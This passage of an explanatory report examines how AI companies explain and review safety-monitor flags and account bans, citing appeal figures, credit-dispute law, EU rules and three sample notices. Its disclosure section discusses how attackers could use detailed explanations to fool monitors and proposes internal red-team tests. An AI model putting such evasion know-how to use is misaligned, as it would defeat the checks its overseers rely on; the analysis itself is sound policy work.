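People who lose their whole account have a more formal route. Anthropic lets them log in to reach an appeal form, and takes complaints about warnings by email. OpenAI tells people to check the notice it sent them for the reason and an appeal link, and asks them to explain why the decision was a mistake. OpenAI commits to less in its general policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, which says it "may" give reasons and "may" reassess the case in light of new information, though it will reverse its action if the appeal succeeds. Neither company's instructions set a deadline for an answer.

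In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing access without a clear explanation and waiting several days without a reply to an appeal. The user suspected a fault in the account system or a false safety flag, but could not tell which.

### Why few overturned bans doesn't mean few mistakes

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, January 2026). The latest figures are much higher (Anthropic, July 2026). The table also includes earlier figures (Anthropic, February 2025; Anthropic, August 2025).

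| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of bans in late 2025 that were mistakes may be higher or lower than 3.3%. There were only 36 appeals for every 1,000 bans, and the people who appealed may have been more or less likely than others to have a good case. Reviewers can also reject good appeals.

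Very different error rates fit the same figures. If half of all wrongly banned people appealed and reviewers recognised every mistake, the 1,700 overturned bans would imply 3,400 wrongful bans, or 0.2% of all bans. If only one in 20 appealed and reviewers recognised a quarter of the mistakes, there would have been 136,000 wrongful bans, or 9.4%.

Many bans may also be unrelated to a safety monitor. For example, Anthropic bans accounts that people create from unsupported locations. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), users report losing their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Such a ban may follow the company's rules even if the person never sent a dangerous request. The figures also leave out people who had a message blocked but kept their account.

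The rise to 10.6% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or banned a different mix of accounts. The counts may also not be comparable, because its 2025 updates mention only usage policy violations, while its 2026 updates also mention its terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes how users can complain but gives no appeal counts; OpenAI publishes its EU moderation data in separate spreadsheets. The European Commission reports that online platforms overall reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. That share is much higher than Anthropic's, but most of those platforms moderate posts and videos, so the comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

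A company could estimate its error rate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans. If they found 50 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the rate would be about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Reviewers would still need evidence from the banned people, some of whom won't reply.

### What disputes over credit files found

The US Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach in its 2012 study of credit reports. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three main credit agencies, whether or not they already suspected a mistake. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. After disputes, the agencies changed the reports of about 21% of all participants. About 13% had their score change, and about 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

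About four in five of the people who disputed their credit reports got a change, but only one in five of all participants had a report that needed correcting. The share of successful appeals can similarly overstate how many bans are wrong.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency must generally investigate a dispute within 30 days, free of charge. It must pass the dispute to the lender or other company that supplied the information, and correct or delete anything that turns out to be wrong or unverifiable. A person who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file.

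In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 people from the study who had unresolved disputes. Nearly 70% still believed that some of the information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up. Disputes can stall when the agency relies on the company that made the mistake to check it, which is a good reason to have someone new review a monitor's flag.

The Act covers credit agencies and the companies that supply or use their reports, so it doesn't give someone a right to dispute a flag in an AI company's own records. The company could still copy the Act's deadline and its requirement to remove whatever can't be verified.

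### Which EU rights reach a safety monitor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over some fully automated decisions. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result.

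The court held that the explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

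This right applies only when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A ban from a tool that someone needs for their work might qualify, but a blocked message that another model answers a moment later probably doesn't. The right can still apply when a human is involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

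The Digital Services Act gives users of online services more detailed protection. When a company that stores users' content restricts that content, or suspends an account because of it, the company must give the user a statement of reasons. This must include the facts it relied on, the rule it thinks the user broke, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also run a free complaint system in which qualified staff supervise the decisions. Users can take some disputes to an independent body, but its decision isn't binding.

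A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit these categories neatly. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its report under the Act, but says that users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. The complaint rules are therefore more likely to help people when a company removes a chatbot they published than when a monitor blocks their private request. Independent review is also limited. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), this independent body takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, none of which is an AI assistant.

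ChatGPT's search feature might face stricter rules because it reaches about 185.6 million people a month in the EU, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, and the threshold is 45 million. Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, reported that the European Commission was still assessing the service in April 2026. The stricter rules would add duties such as risk assessments and audits, but they wouldn't turn a private chat into public content.

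Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

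Even after that date, Article 86 won't apply to most safety monitors, because the Act's list of high-risk uses is limited to areas such as hiring, credit and education. It might apply if an employer used a monitor's flags to evaluate its staff. For example, if an engineer lost a promotion because their agent had tripped the monitor several times, the employer might have to explain what part the flags played in the decision.

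### How much to disclose

Companies have a good reason not to explain every flag fully, since attackers would read the explanations too. Dugan and colleagues' AI-text detectors, for example, became much easier to fool once a model editing the text had a list of the features the detectors used. Attackers can also combine notices from many accounts, so a detail that seems harmless in one notice may be useful alongside details from the others.

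Keeping the reason for a flag secret can hurt innocent people more than attackers. Attackers can still see whether a request gets through, and they may have more time for repeated attempts than a contractor with a deadline. When bad cases are rare, most flagged people are innocent, and the company needs their complaints to find out where its monitor goes wrong.

People can't appeal a flag they don't know about. Telling them only the flag's category reveals little about the monitor, but it rarely helps them show that the monitor made a mistake. Pointing to the command or passage that raised the score gives them something to check. It also gives attackers a clue, but a much smaller one than the monitor's weights and threshold would, which people rarely need in order to correct a factual error.

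A company could measure the risk by having its own testers try to get past the monitor, some with category notices and others with fuller ones. If the testers with fuller notices succeeded only slightly more often, the company would have little reason to withhold those notices. It would need to repeat the test after changing the monitor.

Anthropic could also give fuller reasons only to verified users, who have more to lose if they misuse them. It already relaxes its cyber safeguards for verified professionals. But this would exclude people who can't or won't verify their identity, including students with no organisation behind them. Reports of bans after checks of Russian documents may also put some people off verifying.

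Another option is to show the full record (the feature values, the contributions and the baseline) to an independent reviewer, who could order a correction without revealing all of it to the user. This resembles the EU court's solution for trade secrets. Independent review works only if the reviewer understands the monitor and can overrule the company. The reviewer would also lack facts that only the user knows, so the user would still need to learn roughly what the dispute was about. The limited number of counterfactual queries that Huang and Grote propose could help them find out.

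### Three notices for the same flag

In the example flag, an agent handled login credentials and contacted an outside server with little sign that the user had authorised it. The simplest notice would give only a category:

> We blocked this session because our safety system detected a cybersecurity risk. The system sometimes blocks harmless work. You can edit your request or send feedback.

A second version could give the two largest contributions compared with near misses:

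> We blocked this session because it scored above our safety limit. Compared with sessions that narrowly passed, two things raised its score most: there was little sign that you had authorised the agent's actions, and the agent contacted an outside server.

A third could concentrate on the missing authorisation and explain how to prove it:

> We blocked this session because your agent read login credentials at 14:02 and contacted backup.example.com at 14:03, and we found no clear record that you had approved this. If you had approved it, please send us a dated approval from the system's owner. If our record of the agent's actions is wrong, please tell us what to correct. A reviewer who can lift the block will reply within two working days.

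The four tests drawn from US credit law give different results for each:

| Test | Category only | Top contributions | Missing authorisation and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Fails | Partly passes, but doesn't identify the server | Passes |
| True to the score | Fails, because it names no factor that the monitor scored | Passes, and states the baseline | Passes if the monitor's authorisation feature covers this kind of approval |
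| Complete as to principal factors | Fails | Covers 1.25 of the 1.55 points | Covers 1.45 of the 1.55 points |
| Checkable by the recipient | Fails | Partly passes, but points to no record | Passes |

The second notice is accurate but leaves out the credentials, so it wouldn't help a user discover the configuration-file mistake described earlier. The third notice gives the time of the supposed access, which the user can compare with the agent's log.

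The third notice also reveals less about the monitor than one might expect. An attacker learns that approval matters, but the company asks for proof from the system's owner rather than relying on a sentence typed into the chat. The notice omits the weights, the threshold and the security vocabulary, which added only 0.1 points compared with near misses.

However, the company should send this notice only if proof of approval could change the result. It could in this case, but the monitor would flag the session of the security contractor described earlier even with full authorisation, so that contractor could spend days collecting documents that made no difference. The company would need to send such a case to a reviewer with the power to allow the session despite the flag and, if the reviewer refused, give the contractor the reviewer's own reasons.
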